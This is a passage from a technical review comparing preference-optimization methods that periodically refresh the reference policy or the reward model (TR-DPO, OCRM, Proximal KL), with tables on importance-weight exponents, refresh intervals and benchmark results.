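The importance weights may not explain even this remainder, because the language-model experiments flatten them almost completely. The main setting raises the weights to the power 0.001. A pair with a log-ratio of 100 then has a weight of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ instead of $e^{100}$, and one with a log-ratio of −100 has a weight of 0.90. In the main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues also use relative weights with a 10% share for the current policy, which limits each weight to 10 before flattening. Since $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, the weights can increase a pair's influence by at most about 0.2%. They compare the exponent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for their 106-token chat responses that would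 require an exponent of 0.0094, about nine times larger.

They also varied the exponent in two-stage runs without relative weights:

| Exponent | Weight of a pair with log-ratio 100 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3 |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3 |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2 |
| PPO, no retraining | – | 64.4 |

Stronger weighting brought no consistent improvement. No experiment retrains the reward model with every weight equal to 1, but an exponent of 0.001 comes very close to that and did as well as any other setting. The weights therefore probably contribute little in these experiments. A new reward model may help simply because it makes somewhat different mistakes from the old one, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old model's mistakes gains less from them.

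### Renewing the model that generates the responses

Bai and colleagues refreshed both the anchor and the generating policy, on separate schedules. Their rewards came from a verifier that checked the final answers to mathematics problems, not from preference pairs, so new responses needed no human labels.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each update used 256 newly generated responses, but the copy of the model that generated them was replaced only every 64 updates. This imitates systems that generate responses and train in parallel. They compared four methods, all of which use token ratios to correct for the older generating policy:

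| Method | Limit on policy movement | Anchor refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | None | No anchor |
| CISPO | Caps each token ratio at 5 | No anchor |
| GRPO | PPO clipping around the anchor | Every 32 updates |
| Proximal KL | KL penalty towards the anchor | Every 16 updates |

The methods without an anchor often collapsed. At 1.7 billion parameters, CISPO improved at first, then lost much of its accuracy on the training problems. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, both CISPO and the plain policy gradient fell sharply after good early progress. GRPO and Proximal KL did not collapse at any size, and Proximal KL learned faster. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates with Proximal KL and about 640 with GRPO. But Proximal KL also refreshed its anchor twice as often, so the faster learning could come from the looser long-run constraint as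 well as from the KL penalty.

Another set of experiments controlled how old the responses were, measured in policy versions, and reused each batch for four updates. In all seven comparisons with off-policy data, Proximal KL had higher average accuracy than GRPO across eight mathematics benchmarks, by up to 2.6 points. With fresh responses used only once, the two methods performed about equally.

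In a separate ablation of the importance weights, Bai and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on responses 16 versions old, with the same KL penalty and three kinds of weighting. Token ratios maintained accuracy on held-out problems, but accuracy fell substantially with a sequence-level weight and with no weight. The sequence-level weight was the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays close to 1, so it unsurprisingly did little better than no weight. The ablation did not include the exact response weight. Among these experiments, it provides the clearest evidence that weighting helps with old responses, but it used verifier rewards, and token ratios would not give an unbiased estimate of a preference loss.

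### What the three designs isolate

The experiments refresh different things, and only some include a comparison with a weaker penalty:

| Design | Anchor refresh | Responses and labels | Importance weights | Comparison with a weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | Every 32 or 512 steps, or gradual | Stored pairs throughout | None | Several values of $\beta$ at equal KL divergence, one model |
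| OCRM | Every 100,000 generated responses | Stored pairs for the reward model, new responses for PPO | On the reward model's loss, almost equal to 1 | Several values of $\beta$ for ordinary PPO |
| Proximal KL | Every 16 updates | New responses from a model renewed every 64 updates, scored by a verifier | Token ratios | None |

Ackermann and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ improved ordinary PPO, but no value they tried matched OCRM's gold score or its reward at a given KL divergence. A weaker penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. Because the comparison used the complete OCRM method, it does not separate the effect of the moving anchor from that of the retrained reward model.

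None of the three designs collects new preference labels, so none of them tests the main theoretical benefit of refreshing, which is that new labelled pairs return the importance weights of a preference loss to 1.

### How often to refresh

Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the interval between hard updates most systematically. The table gives the results for DPO, with the number of refreshes calculated for one pass through the data:

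| Interval (steps) | Pythia 2.8B on HH: refreshes | Wins / losses against DPO (%) | Llama 3 Base: refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 29 | 26.4 |
| 32 | – | – | 14 | 27.7 |
| 64 | 19 | 29.6 / 51.0 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8 / 40.0 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0 / 35.0 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8 / 34.2 | – | – |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8 / 34.6 | – | – |
| Never | 0 | – | 0 | 18.2 |

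Pythia did best with one or two refreshes, and with 19 it did clearly worse than ordinary DPO. Llama 3 did best with 14. Intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable. Pythia's decline would be expected if too many refreshes make the penalty too weak, since 20 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ correspond to one round at 0.0025, half the value at which Liu and colleagues' Tulu model produced degenerate text. A good interval for one model therefore can't be inferred from another's, particularly if $\beta$ or the learning rate also differs.

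The soft updates are harder to interpret. Gorbatovski and colleagues state that they apply one at every training step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the anchor would then trail the policy by 9 steps on average, about the same as with a hard update every 16 steps. Yet these two settings scored 17.2% and 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3. They may have applied the soft updates less often than stated, so a developer who copies the published values of $\alpha$ may get different results.

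In OCRM, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 responses gave a higher final gold score than retraining more often, and a better score at the same KL divergence. But each stage also restarts the value network, whose predictions are poor for roughly the first 20,000 responses, so much of a short stage relies on bad estimates. The benefit of longer stages may therefore not carry over to DPO, which has no value network. The win rate rose with the number of stages, from 68.6% after two to 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, though each stage also added 100,000 responses of PPO training.

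Bai and colleagues trained on responses of different ages. When the age rose from 4 to 16 policy versions, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1% with GRPO and rose from 48.1% to 48.4% with Proximal KL. They also changed how many future tokens Proximal KL's penalty covers, so age was not the only difference between its two settings. The plain policy gradient tolerated old responses at 1.7 billion parameters with a low learning rate, but it did not sustain its gains when they doubled the learning rate, and its accuracy dropped sharply at 4 billion parameters with responses 16 versions old. A higher learning rate changes the policy more from one version to the next, so responses of the same age can be further off-policy.
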